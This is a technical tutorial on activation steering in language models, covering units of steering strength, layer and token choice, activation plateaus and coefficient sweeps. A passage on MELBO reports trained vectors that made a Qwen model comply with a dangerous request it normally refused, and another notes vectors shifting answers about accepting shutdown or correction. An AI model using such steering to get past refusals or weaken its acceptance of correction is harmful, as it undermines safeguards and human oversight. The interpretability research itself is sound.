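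For a sparse autoencoder feature, another possible unit is the feature's highest recorded activation. Expressing the steering strength as a multiple of it shows whether the intervention stays within the feature's observed range. If the feature's dictionary vector has length 1, an activation of 30 contributes a vector of length 30 to the reconstruction.

That maximum depends on how much text the researcher searched. For values that follow a bell curve, the expected maximum is about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean among 1,000 tokens and 4.9 among a million. Feature activations are usually zero with occasional large values, so their maximum can grow faster, and a single unusual token can determine it. A high percentile varies less from sample to sample, but the researcher still has to report the text and the number of tokens.

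### One intervention in different units

The table converts Zhou's dose of half a natural difference into the other units. It pairs the smaller fear vector with the smaller residual norm and the larger vector with the larger norm. This pairing fits the reported ratio of about seven. The rows for standard deviations and maximum activation use invented values, a d′ of 2 and a maximum component of 100, to show the calculation.

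| Unit | Norm 244, difference 33 | Norm 391, difference 59 |
|---|---|---|
| α on the raw difference of means | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| α on a unit vector | 16.5 | 29.5 |
| Fraction of the layer's mean norm | 0.068 | 0.075 |
| Fraction of own norm, for a token twice the mean length | 0.034 | 0.038 |
| Natural differences | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Standard deviations within a class, if d′ = 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Fraction of maximum activation, if the maximum is 100 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
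| Multiples of mean norm / √n, with n = 3,584 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| Turn of a perpendicular activation of mean length | 3.9° | 4.3° |

The first and fifth rows agree because the raw vector is itself a difference of means from the layer where it is added. This wouldn't hold for a probe's weights, whose length depends on how the probe was trained and how its inputs were scaled.

For one vector at one layer, changing between fixed-length units only relabels the axis of the sweep. The choice of unit matters only when you compare vectors, layers or models. For those comparisons, a fraction of the median norm is the best default for setting strengths, and the number of natural differences is also worth reporting. If a paper also gives the length of the added vector and the norms of the steered tokens, readers can convert to most other units.

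Interventions with the same relative strength can still have different effects. Zhou's intervention turned activations by about 4 degrees per layer and changed many of the model's decisions. Louapre's Eiffel Tower vector barely changed the model's behavior when it turned activations by less than about 18 degrees. The tasks were very different, since Zhou's model chose among three ratings while Louapre's wrote free text, but the direction presumably matters too.

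### A comparison of model sizes

In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen show how a raw unit can confuse a comparison between models. They audited 17 models from five families, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. They mainly asked whether concepts become easier to steer as models grow, and tested this in detail on five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

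For each concept, such as Paris, they subtracted the average activation on neutral sentences from the average on sentences about the concept. They then added this difference to the model's activations while it read neutral prompts. In the simplest version of the test, they used the raw vector with a fixed coefficient and a fixed layer, and measured the probability of the concept's first token. The effect on that probability grew steadily with model size.

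However, the five models had received interventions of different strengths. The raw vector's length ranged from 0.12 to 0.27 of the residual norm, with no consistent relation to model size, so a coefficient of 1 turned the residual vector by about 7 to 15 degrees.

Wu, Zhao and Chen made three corrections:

- They scaled a unit vector to a fraction of the residual norm.
- They measured how much the vector favored the target concept's words over those of a matched concept, such as Tokyo for Paris.
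- They chose the layer and strength on some concepts and tested them on others, using 24 concepts in total.

With all three corrections, steering worked at every model size, but the trend with size was no longer statistically significant. The estimated effect rose by 0.31 per doubling of model size, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.73, so a moderate increase is still possible. The paper estimates that ruling out an increase of 0.3 per doubling would take three to four times as many concepts or models.

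The paper concludes that any one of the corrections removes the apparent trend, but its breakdown doesn't establish this for the unit, because no case changes only the unit. All four cases use the corrected measure of the effect. They differ in whether the vectors are raw or normalized and whether the layer and strength are fixed or selected. None has a significant trend. With raw vectors and a fixed layer and strength, the slope is 0.22, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.62, so the corrected measure was enough by itself to remove the significance.

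The fully corrected slope is also at least as large as the raw one, so the corrections made the increase uncertain but did not show that it was absent. The unit alone cannot easily explain a steady rise either, because the relative strength went up and down across the models. The measurements do show that the raw comparison was invalid. The same objection applies to findings of the opposite trend, such as earlier work on Llama 2, cited by Wu, Zhao and Chen, in which steering became less effective as models grew.

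Normalizing the strength didn't make a fixed setting fair for comparing models either. With a vector as long as the residual norm, added two thirds of the way through each model, the share of concepts that passed the controls was 0.50, 0.88, 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25, from the smallest model to the largest, which could look like a decline with size. After the layer and strength were selected on separate concepts, the shares were 0.71, 1.00, 0.79, 0.79 and 0.75. The fixed layer was too early for every model, and the best strength varied between models, even as a fraction of the norm.

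### Rotation and the length of the result

Adding a steering vector usually changes both the direction and the length of an activation. Rotating the activation lets a researcher set the two separately. Aparin and Gaintseva compared six interventions in seven models, using directions for truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment, applied three quarters of the way through each model.

In the formulas below, r is the token's norm and w is the unit vector along the part of h perpendicular to d. The target γ is the cosine similarity between the steered activation and d. For the fixed-angle rotation, φ is the angle between h and d, and Δ is the reduction in that angle.

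| Intervention | Steered activation | Same for every token | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed addition | h + αd | α | Changes |
| Fixed addition, rescaled | r(h + αd) / ‖h + αd‖ | α | Stays at r |
| Matched addition | h + αd, with α set for each token | γ | Changes |
| Rotation to a target | r(γd + √(1 − γ²) w) | γ | Stays at r |
| Rotation by a fixed angle | r(cos(φ − Δ) d + sin(φ − Δ) w) | Δ, until h reaches d | Stays at r |
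| Rotation with scaling | βr(γd + √(1 − γ²) w) | γ and β | Becomes βr |

If γ₀ is the cosine before steering, matched addition needs

α = r [γ√(1 − γ₀²) / √(1 − γ²) − γ₀]

When the activation is perpendicular to the direction, γ₀ is zero and α/r is γ/√(1 − γ²), which converts a target cosine into a fraction of the token's norm. A fixed target can also weaken the concept, because α is negative for any token whose cosine already exceeds γ.

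A norm-matched control adds a vector of the same length as the steering vector. Rescaling the steered activation to its original length does not guarantee that the two added vectors match in length.

The table shows the results for rotation with scaling. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and the ratios compare the steered model's perplexity on ordinary text with the unsteered model's. The task change is the average improvement on the steered behaviors, in percentage points.

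| γ | Equivalent α/r | Task change, β = 1 | Perplexity ratio, β = 1 | Perplexity ratio, β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | +1.6 | 1.10 | 1.12 |
| 0.3 | 0.31 | +6.0 | 1.71 | 1.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | +6.7 | 7.98 | 6.21 |
| 0.7 | 0.98 | +3.5 | 151.8 | 83.5 |

The angle largely determined the effect on the task. Varying β from 0.9 to 1.2 changed the task result by at most 2.5 points at any γ. The benefit of a longer activation, described earlier, appeared mainly at strengths that few people would use. At γ = 0.7, making the activation 20% longer reduced perplexity by a factor of 1.8 but still left it at 83.5 times the baseline. Up to γ = 0.3, where perplexity stayed below twice the baseline, the extra length made almost no difference.

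Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that strong steering at a fixed length leaves less room for the rest of the activation's content. Their comparison of matched addition and rotation to a target supports this. Both methods produce the same direction, but addition produces longer activations and did much less damage at high γ. Fixed addition fits the explanation less well, because rescaling the result to the activation's original length made little difference.

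How the turn is distributed across tokens also matters. At large strengths, rotation by a fixed angle caused much higher perplexity than rescaled addition, although both preserved length and had the same average cosine with d. A fixed addition barely turns a very long activation, while a fixed rotation turns it as far as any other. Tokens with unusually long activations may account for part of the difference in perplexity, though the experiment didn't isolate them.

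Rotation is easier to tune when activation norms differ greatly between models. To reach the same average cosine, the additive methods needed a much wider search over α for Gemma than for the other models, while the search over angles depended much less on the norm. But angle and norm don't fully specify an intervention. When Aparin and Gaintseva kept the target cosine and the norm fixed and turned the rest of the activation by 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees), perplexity rose by another 22% to 23%.

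## Choose the layer and positions where the change will reach the output

Turning an activation by 20 degrees at one layer can change the text a little or a lot, because every later layer processes the altered activation. The effect also depends on the direction of the turn, how many layers remain, and the tokens at which the researcher makes the change.

### What later layers do to an added vector

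Suppose a researcher adds αv to the activation h at some layer. Because each layer adds its output to the stream, Taimeskhanov and colleagues write the final residual stream as

h + αv + R(α)

where R(α) is the sum of everything the later layers write. Without steering, the stream would end at h + R(0), so steering changes it by

αv + [R(α) − R(0)]

The first term is the added vector itself, which makes up a smaller share of the stream as the stream's norm grows with depth. The bracketed term is the later layers' reaction to that vector. These layers amplify the change if they write more along v, or along other directions with a similar effect on the output, and damp it if they write against v. Normalization keeps the reaction bounded however large α becomes, so the added vector dominates at very large α, but at ordinary strengths the reaction can matter more.

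In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) tracked such changes through two models. They used reinforcement learning on math problems to train a separate steering vector for each layer, then compared the residual stream with and without each vector at every later layer. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one layer after the vector was added, the changes at individual tokens still pointed in almost the same direction as the average change (cosine similarity of at least 0.8). The similarity fell in later layers but stayed above 0.3, and it rose again near the output. The later layers had turned a constant addition into changes that varied from token to token around a common direction.

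The changes that early vectors caused at later layers were nearly perpendicular to the vectors trained at those layers, so an early vector doesn't simply turn into the one that would work there. Yet by the end of the model, the average changes produced by steering at any two layers before the last had a cosine similarity of at least 0.75. Steering at the last layer produced a very different change, with a similarity of about 0.21 to the others.

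### Gain, and the limits of a linear estimate

Let f be the function that the rest of the model computes, from the activation at one layer to the logits. For a small addition,

f(h + αv) ≈ f(h) + αJv

J is the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each output changes with each coordinate of the activation. If v is a unit vector, the length of Jv is the gain of v, which is how much the output changes per unit of length added along v.

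Gain can vary greatly between directions. The Jacobian has a set of perpendicular input directions, called right singular vectors, and the gain of each is its singular value. The squared gain of any other direction is a weighted average of the squared singular values. If an activation has 4,096 coordinates, and the gain is 10 along ten of the singular vectors and 0.1 along the rest, a random direction has a typical gain of about 0.5. A random vector must then be about 20 times as long as one along a high-gain direction to change the output by the same amount. *JIVE* (2026) gives this explanation for why random changes to the internal state of image generators barely altered the picture.

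A vector with high gain can still fail to produce the desired effect, because it can change many logits without changing the relevant ones. If the effect is measured by a single number, such as the difference between the logits for "yes" and "no", the predicted change from adding αv is αg·v, where g is the gradient of that number with respect to the activation. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) applies the same reasoning to unwanted effects, which should be larger when v overlaps with the gradients of many other features.

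Adding a vector of a given length changes the direction of a longer activation less, so a fair comparison of gains between layers requires multiplying each layer's gain by its residual norm.

In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) added random vectors 1% as long as the activation at each layer of Gemma 2 2B and divided the change in the logits by the length added. Across layers, this sensitivity had a correlation of between −0.73 and −0.99 with the effect of steering, depending on the task. Depth alone could produce this correlation, because sensitivity per unit of length tends to fall as activations get longer in later layers, while the steering effect rose with depth. The correlation therefore doesn't establish that sensitive layers are bad places to steer.

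The linear estimate becomes less reliable as the addition gets longer. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) notes that the neglected terms grow with the square of its length, so doubling a small α doubles the predicted effect but roughly quadruples the error. A quick check is to double α and see whether the change in the logits also doubles. Even if it does, the estimate applies only near the original activation, and the gain may be very different a little farther away.

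### Activation plateaus

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) found such a change in gain in GPT-2 small, described in *Interim research report*. They took the activation at the last token of a 10-token text, near the start of the model, and rotated it toward random directions without changing its length. The next-token probabilities barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. This flat region around a real activation is called an activation plateau. Artificial activations drawn from a bell-curve distribution had no plateau around them.

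They also found that turning an activation toward another real one changed the output sooner than turning it toward a random one. Heimersheim later lost confidence in this finding, because a baseline effect might explain much of the difference. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) measured the gap by adding vectors of increasing length. The output changed fastest at an average length of about 21 when the vectors pointed toward real activations and 26 when they pointed toward random ones. With a typical norm of 56, these are relative strengths of 0.37 and 0.47.

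In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took the activation after the first layer and moved it in 50 steps from its value on one prompt to its value on another. They used Qwen2 and OLMo models with up to 7 billion parameters. When the prompts called for different continuations, the output stayed close to the first prompt's output, jumped somewhere in the middle, and then stayed close to the second's. When the prompts were similar, the output changed steadily. Janiak and colleagues call the flat areas stable regions. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jumps were sharper in larger models and became sharper during training, while in untrained models the output changed almost linearly. Results were similar in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

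Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, investigated what causes the flat regions, or plateaus, in GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers. The plateaus became flatter and their edges sharper as the number of layers between the intervention and the measurement grew. Holding the feed-forward networks' outputs constant removed the plateaus, while holding attention's outputs constant had little effect. A version of the model without LayerNorm had almost identical plateaus. The feed-forward networks' Jacobians were small on the plateaus and spiked at the edges, so a gain measured at the original activation can badly underestimate the effect of a stronger push.

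Small reductions at each layer can add up to a nearly flat plateau. If every layer shrank a deviation by 10% relative to the rest of the stream, only 4% would remain after 30 layers. A deviation that crosses the plateau's edge grows from layer to layer, until the output resembles that of a different prompt. As the coefficient increased, a steering test would show a series of null results and then a sudden effect. Louapre's Eiffel Tower vector, which did little at a coefficient of 8 and clearly worked at 11, fits this pattern, although the experiment didn't test for a plateau.

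### Are some directions less protected than others?

One explanation for plateaus is error correction. Many researchers think that models use superposition, which means they represent more concepts than they have dimensions by using directions that aren't quite perpendicular. Each active concept then adds a little noise along the directions of the others. A model that uses superposition has to suppress this noise while still responding to the concepts. If this suppression causes plateaus, a push along one concept's direction should get past a plateau more easily than an equal push spread over two.

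Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this prediction, mainly in Gemma 2 9B. They rotated the activation h at layer 2 by an angle θ toward a direction, keeping its length constant:

h(θ) = cos θ · h + sin θ · ‖h‖ · u

Here u is the part of the direction that is perpendicular to h, scaled to unit length. They did this at the last token of 30 short texts and recorded how far the residual stream moved at the second-to-last layer. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest θ at which the median movement exceeds a threshold. For each pair of directions, the threshold was half the largest movement that the less effective direction could produce.

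They then rotated toward mixtures of two perpendicular directions, cos φ · u₁ + sin φ · u₂, and fitted the plateau-breaking angles to

(sin θ cos φ / sin θ₁)ᵖ + (sin θ sin φ / sin θ₂)ᵖ = 1

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the angles for each direction alone. At p = 2 the curve is an ellipse, and mixing the directions gives no protection. At higher p, a mixture needs a larger turn. If each direction alone breaks the plateau at 20 degrees, an equal mixture also does so at 20 degrees for p = 2, but needs 21 degrees for p = 2.3 and 29 degrees as p approaches infinity.

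| Kind of direction | Mean p | 95% interval | Median p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences of means for a concept | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 2.30 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 2.19 |
| Trained to maximize downstream change | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 2.16 |
| Averaged differences between random texts | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 2.02 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 2.02 |
| Directions of greatest variation | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | 1.97 |

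The concept directions covered 10 natural languages, 9 programming languages and 14 contrasts such as gender and wealth. The researchers used the 318 pairs of directions that were nearly perpendicular. The exponent for concept directions also stayed above 2 in Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Aya Expanse 8B and Yi 1.5 9B. It stayed above 2 when the researchers changed the layers, text, threshold or measure of change, too. When they gradually rotated the concept directions toward random ones, the exponent fell from about 2.4 to 2.

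The dividing line is p = 2 because, in a linear model, the squared length of Jv is a quadratic function of v. A quadratic function of n coordinates can't favor more than n directions over their mixtures, but superposition requires favoring more than n. A linear model could still give p above 2 for a particular pair of directions if their effects partly canceled, but this would have to happen systematically for concept directions and not for the controls.

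The result shows that the models respond to these concept directions differently from arbitrary ones, but not that error correction is the cause. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim point out that plateaus could reflect a general robustness that models learn, or a tendency to pull unusual activations back toward the usual range. A commenter on the 2024 report had similarly objected that plateaus would arise in any model that behaves correctly on small variations of its input, with or without superposition. In a small artificial network that does correct errors, the exponent was between 3 and 3.4 for the true directions and between 2.3 and 2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them. The lower values in language models could therefore come from imperfect estimates of the directions. In preliminary experiments, however, some directions had a high exponent but didn't otherwise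 behave like concepts.

The protection against mixtures matters little when choosing a steering strength, because at p = 2.3 an equal mixture needs a push only about 5% longer. Differences between individual directions matter much more. In the same experiments, sensitivity, measured by changes in the next-token probabilities, varied by a factor of up to about 70. A turn of 30 degrees toward the low-wealth direction at layer 2 made Gemma write about a man too poor to buy food, and 20 degrees toward the female direction produced text about a woman's earrings.

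### Searching for directions that matter downstream

Because directions differ so much in gain, a researcher can look for effective ones without first choosing a concept. In 2024, researchers introduced a method called MELBO, which adds a vector v of fixed length R at an early layer and trains its direction to change a later layer's activations as much as possible. In its simplest form, it maximizes

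Σ ‖z(v) − z(0)‖², with ‖v‖ = R

where z is the activation at the later layer and the sum runs over prompts and tokens.

When the radius R was too small, the text barely changed, and when it was too large, the model wrote gibberish. For most prompts, a range of values in between produced fluent but different text. In one experiment, the researchers trained 32 vectors on a single dangerous request that a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters normally refused. Most of the vectors only changed the wording of the refusal, but two made the model comply, and two others made it answer as if the question were about a fantasy game. In a smaller Qwen model, 7 of 32 vectors made it work through arithmetic step by step, and one of these raised its accuracy from 11% to 63%.

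Random vectors had no such useful range. At the lengths where trained vectors worked, random ones did little more than make the model rephrase its answer. This was an impression from many experiments, not a systematic measurement, but the geometry makes it plausible. In 4,096 dimensions, a random vector's component along any given direction is typically 1/64 of its length, so the vector would need a length of about 320 to move the activation by 5 along a particular concept. If the residual norm is 100, adding a vector that long turns the activation by about 73 degrees, almost entirely in irrelevant directions.

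A later method uses the Jacobian J between the two layers instead of training. For small R, the sum above is approximately ‖Jv‖², so the best direction is the right singular vector of J with the largest singular value. To find it, the researcher starts with a random vector, multiplies it by J and then by the transpose of J, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats. This takes about 15 passes through the model per pair of layers, so researchers can practically search every pair.

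In a Qwen3 base model with 1.7 billion parameters, the best vector found this way raised accuracy on simple arithmetic from 6% to 90% but lowered accuracy on hard word problems from 79% to 68%. The strength also needed adjustment, because vectors of length 10 made the text incoherent when added at early layers and had weak effects at late ones. Scaling each vector to 0.35 of the residual norm, which turns the residual by about 19 degrees, largely fixed both problems.

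This success conflicts with a result from the 2024 experiments, where directions from a linear approximation produced nothing interesting at any length in a Qwen model with 1.8 billion parameters. The later search covered 378 pairs of layers and kept the best result, which may explain the difference. In a 14-billion-parameter model, high-gain vectors from both methods shifted answers about accepting shutdown or correction more than a difference of means did, but at large strengths they more often prevented a clear answer.

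### Early, middle or late

A change at an early layer usually needs a smaller α to produce the same angle, but it has to pass through more layers, which make plateaus flatter. A concept may therefore need a larger angle at an early layer than at a middle one, and its effect may appear more suddenly. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) suggests that steering earlier also leaves the model more computation to correct the change, and that this may be why one Llama model's resistance was easier to study with steering at layer 33 than at layer 50.

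A change made in a late layer passes through fewer layers that could weaken it, but it also has fewer ways to affect the output. After the last layer, only normalization and the output matrix remain, so an added vector mainly raises the scores of the tokens it aligns with. Sinii and colleagues found that their last-layer vector in the Qwen model mostly promoted the word "To" at the start of the answer. Appending "To" to the prompt gave about 75% of the vector's improvement in accuracy. A late vector can also fail completely, as did one discussed later that was added at layer 40 of 42.

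Researchers often choose a middle layer as a compromise. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), for instance, steers at layer 40 so that half the network remains to act on the vector. *TopoSteer* (2026) reports that in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, steering at layer 15 improved performance, while steering at early layers had almost no effect and steering at other layers made it worse. Such a comparison ranks layers fairly only if the relative steering strength is the same at each layer.

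Steering at the middle layer can have no effect when the concept is close to a specific output word. Billa tried to steer answers to prompts about London toward Paris in Gemma 2 2B and a small OLMo 2 model. Steering at the middle layer didn't change the answers in either model, but steering at a later layer did (layer 22 of 26 in Gemma). This agrees with the earlier comparison of Qwen3 models, where a layer two thirds of the way through was too early for every model.

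According to Billa, a direction steers well once the model's output matrix can decode the concept from it. The logit lens tests this by applying the model's final normalization and output matrix to an intermediate activation and checking whether the correct answer scores highest. In Gemma, the correct answer never scored highest before layer 16, although a nonlinear probe at layer 5 predicted the next item in a sequence with 91% accuracy. Across 24 pairs of answer classes, the best logit-lens accuracy at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect, depending on the model.

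These results support using the logit lens to choose a layer for single-word answers. They are weaker evidence that middle-layer steering can't work, because the main experiments added the raw difference of means, whose relative strength can vary between layers. The correlation between logit-lens accuracy and steering effect across layers fell to about 0.5 when Billa controlled for depth. The logit lens may be the wrong way to choose a layer for broader behaviors. In Billa's demonstration with a Llama model, a refusal direction worked at the middle layer.

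Two other measurements can narrow the choice of layer before any steering. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) measures how well the differences from individual prompt pairs agree at each layer, and finds that strong steering is more common at layers where they agree well. The best layers depended heavily on the concept, so testing only one fixed layer made some usable directions look unreliable. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) measures how far a prompt that asks for a trait moves the activations. In 8 of 9 combinations of model and trait, the layer that earlier researchers had selected for steering was either the last layer that contributed a large shift or the one after it.

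A reasonable test therefore covers several layers between about a third of the way through the model and near its end, using the same relative strength at each. A null result at a single layer is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the direction.

### One layer or several

Adding vectors at several layers lowers the strength needed at each, especially if the vectors point the same way. Four identical vectors can each be a quarter as long as the single vector they replace, while four perpendicular ones of equal length must each be half as long. Each addition also changes the outputs of later layers, so the total change can be larger or smaller than the sum of the added vectors.

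Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitSteer*, tried to keep such additions from interfering with each other. In successive layers, they looked for sparse autoencoder features that were active on the same inputs, pointed in similar directions, and appeared more often on examples of the target behavior. At each layer, they added a multiple of the selected features' average direction. When each of the nine methods tested used its best coefficient, only CircuitSteer reduced the behavior without ruining the text in all eight combinations of model and task.

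The comparison with a single-layer version is less clear. The table gives the reduction in the behavior's score and the steered text's perplexity relative to unsteered text.

| Model and behavior | Several layers: reduction | Perplexity ratio | One layer: reduction | Perplexity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, toxicity | 0.075 | 1.06 | 0.057 | 0.94 |
| Gemma 2 2B, sycophancy | 0.054 | 1.04 | Text unusable | Above 1.5 or near 0 |
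| Llama 3.1 8B, toxicity | 0.090 | 0.12 | 0.090 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, sycophancy | 0.128 | 1.49 | 0.193 | 1.04 |

In Llama, the single-layer version did better than the full method on both measures for sycophancy (agreeing with the user), although the paper concludes that coordinating several layers is necessary. The two versions tied on toxicity, where perplexity ratios of 0.12 suggest that both produced repetitive text. The coefficient was the same for both versions within each model, so the multi-layer version probably applied a larger total dose. Its advantage on Gemma is therefore hard to attribute to coordination.

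A comparison with difference-of-means vectors is fairer in this respect, because each version used its own best coefficient. The version that used several layers gave the larger reduction in four of the five combinations where both versions had a usable setting. The choice of vectors also matters. When Saadatinia and colleagues added differences of means at the same layers as CircuitSteer, the reduction didn't grow with the number of layers, and the text deteriorated badly.

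Changes can compound across layers because each layer's vector is normally computed from an unsteered model but added to an activation that earlier steering has already changed. Giglemiani and colleagues found weaker plateaus around activations assembled from sparse autoencoder features than around real ones, so a model may also be less robust once steering has made its activations unusual. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) addresses the compounding by computing the vectors in order, with the earlier interventions already in place. Another remedy is to reduce the strength with depth, as *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) does by multiplying a fraction of each layer's median norm by 1 − layer/31. With the default fraction of 0.30, the vector would be 22% of the norm at layer 8 and 7% at layer 24.

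For a first test of whether a model uses a direction, changing one layer is better than changing several, because the relative strength of the change is easy to state and to match with a control. Changing several layers is worth trying if later layers seem to cancel the change.

### One token or every token

The number of steered tokens can change the usable strength more than tenfold. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) added difference-of-means vectors at four sets of positions. These were the largest coefficients it used:

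| Steered tokens | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token only | 50 | 80 |
| All generated tokens | 50 | 80 |
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| All prompt and generated tokens | 3 | 3 |

A coefficient that is moderate for the last prompt token would therefore be far too large for the whole prompt. Attention probably explains much of the difference. If the researcher changes only the last prompt token, later tokens can still attend to the original activations of the rest of the prompt, which they can't do if every prompt token is changed. This would also explain why steering all the generated tokens allowed the same coefficient as steering one prompt token, even though it adds the vector many more times.

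Steering can also cover only some of the tokens. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) describes prefix steering, which keeps the coefficient constant for the last prompt token and the first few generated ones, then sets it to zero. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) steers each token with probability p, which trades the strength of the behavior against fluency. Each token receives pαv on average, but this isn't equivalent to adding pαv to every token. Adding pαv everywhere may do nothing if it leaves every activation on its plateau, while adding αv to a quarter of the tokens may still have an effect.

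The right positions depend on where the model normally carries the information. *Steer Like the LLM* found that prompts asking for a trait shifted some tokens much more than others, so adding the same vector at every position doesn't reproduce a prompt's effect. If the behavior is a single decision, such as whether to refuse, the last prompt token is a natural place to start, provided the direction also came from that position. For a tone or topic that has to last through a long answer, steering the generated tokens is a better first choice. It also avoids changing the very large activations at the start of the prompt.

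## Sweep the steering coefficient

To sweep the steering coefficient, a researcher repeats the same test at many values and records how the behavior and text quality change. If the researcher tests only one value and the behavior doesn't appear, they can't tell whether the value was too low to produce it or so high that the text broke down first.

A reasonable first grid at each layer is zero plus the positive and negative of each strength below. The strengths are fractions of the median residual norm, and the angles assume the activation is perpendicular to the steering direction.

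| Relative strength | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn | 1.4° | 2.9° | 5.7° | 11° | 22° | 39° | 58° |

Each value is double the one before because the right scale varies widely between vectors. It was about 0.07 of the norm per layer for Zhou's fear vector and about 0.5 for the Eiffel Tower vector. Equal steps of 0.1 would put 12 of 16 values above 0.4 and none below 0.1.

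Doubling the strength at each step is too coarse to find the best value. For the Eiffel Tower vector, strengths of 0.4 and 0.8 times the norm correspond to coefficients of 6 and 12, and most of the useful range lies between them. A second pass should add about four values, each 15% above the last, between the highest strength that has little effect and the lowest that ruins the text.

The sweep has to include coefficients high enough to visibly degrade the text. If steering has no effect while the text is still intact, that may only mean the sweep stopped too early. An upper limit taken from another model is unreliable. In *An Algorithmic Account of Few-Shot Concept Induction in Language Models* (2026), higher coefficients kept improving steering in Gemma 2 2B, but similarly high coefficients tended to break steering in the early and middle layers of other models.

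Even a new version of the same vector may need a new sweep. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested coefficients from 1 to 10 and found that vectors built from more examples worked best at higher coefficients. Averaging more examples shortens a raw difference of means, so if the experimenters used raw vectors, the higher coefficients may partly just make up for the lost length.

### Zero and both signs

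The run at α = 0 should go through the same code as the others. With greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable token, this run should reproduce the unsteered answers. *From Behavior to Mechanism* also used it to check whether its copy of the model still behaved like the system that produced the original responses.

Negative coefficients help separate the direction's own effect from general damage. If B(α) is the behavior score at coefficient α, its change from the unsteered score has two parts:

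reversing part = [B(α) − B(−α)] / 2

shared part = [B(α) + B(−α)] / 2 − B(0)

A direction that controls the behavior should produce a large reversing part, while damage tends to appear in the shared part. Raj steered four models with positive and negative coefficients and had another model score their free-text answers from 0 to 4. The last two columns show the results of applying the formulas to these scores.

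| Behavior | Negative | Unsteered | Positive | Reversing part | Shared part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 | 0.71 | −0.23 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 | 0.13 | −0.24 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 | 0.00 | 0.22 |

Sycophancy clearly followed the direction. Hallucination rose equally whether the coefficient was positive or negative, which looks more like disruption than control. This distinction between the two behaviors is approximate because Raj chose the positive and negative strengths separately.

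Adding a direction can also have less effect than subtracting it if the behavior is already near its maximum. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) found that subtracting a refusal vector changed three chat models much more than adding it. The proposed explanation is that training had already pushed refusal close to its maximum. A sweep of only positive coefficients could have made the direction seem to have almost no effect.

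### Covering several layers

Testing five layers at seven strengths and two signs, plus an unsteered run, gives 71 conditions, or 3,550 answers with 50 prompts. Raj reduced the work by first scanning every layer at coefficients −1 and 1, then testing nine values from −2 to 2 at the nine layers around the best one. The selected layers were 35% to 52% of the way through three of the models, but 63% to 70% through Qwen2.5 7B.

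In such a scan, a layer with a wide activation plateau may seem to have no effect at a small coefficient. Raj's measure reduces this risk because it compares the probabilities of two possible answers, which can shift before the model's choice changes.

### Text quality and separate data

Every behavior score needs an accompanying measure of text quality. Perplexity under the unsteered model takes little compute, but it rises when steering succeeds, because the unsteered model assigns lower probability to text on the new topic. It can also be very low for repetitive text, which a count of repeated phrases would detect. In Louapre's sweep, the share of repeated three-word sequences correlated at −0.90 with a judge model's scores for fluency and for following instructions.

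Multiple-choice accuracy can barely change even when the model's generated text collapses. In one experiment with a safety intervention, doubling the strength from its best value cut refusals of harmful requests from 60% to 7.5%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell only from 52.0% to 49.9%.

Some researchers remove broken answers before scoring the behavior. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, discarded answers that had fewer than five tokens, repeated a token more than 15 times in a row, or were extremely improbable under the unsteered model. At one layer, this removed about 24% of the data. Filtering can make strong steering look better than it is, so the results should include both the rate among the remaining answers and the share of all prompts that got a coherent answer with the behavior. If 80 of 100 answers are broken and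 10 of the other 20 show the behavior, the first figure is 50% and the second is 10%.

The researcher also needs separate data for building the vector, choosing the layer and strength, and testing the final choice. Suppose steering does nothing and the behavior occurs half the time. With 50 prompts, each measured rate has a standard error of 7 percentage points. The best of 70 independent settings would appear to raise the behavior by about 17 points by chance.

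### The curve that theory predicts

Taimeskhanov and colleagues worked out what a sweep should look like in a simplified language model. They divided the vocabulary into groups of equal size, each standing for a concept, and assumed that every context contains tokens from only one group. A token is more likely after a context from its own group than after a context from another group. The model learns one vector per context, multiplies it by a matrix to get the logits, and reproduces the probabilities in its training data exactly.

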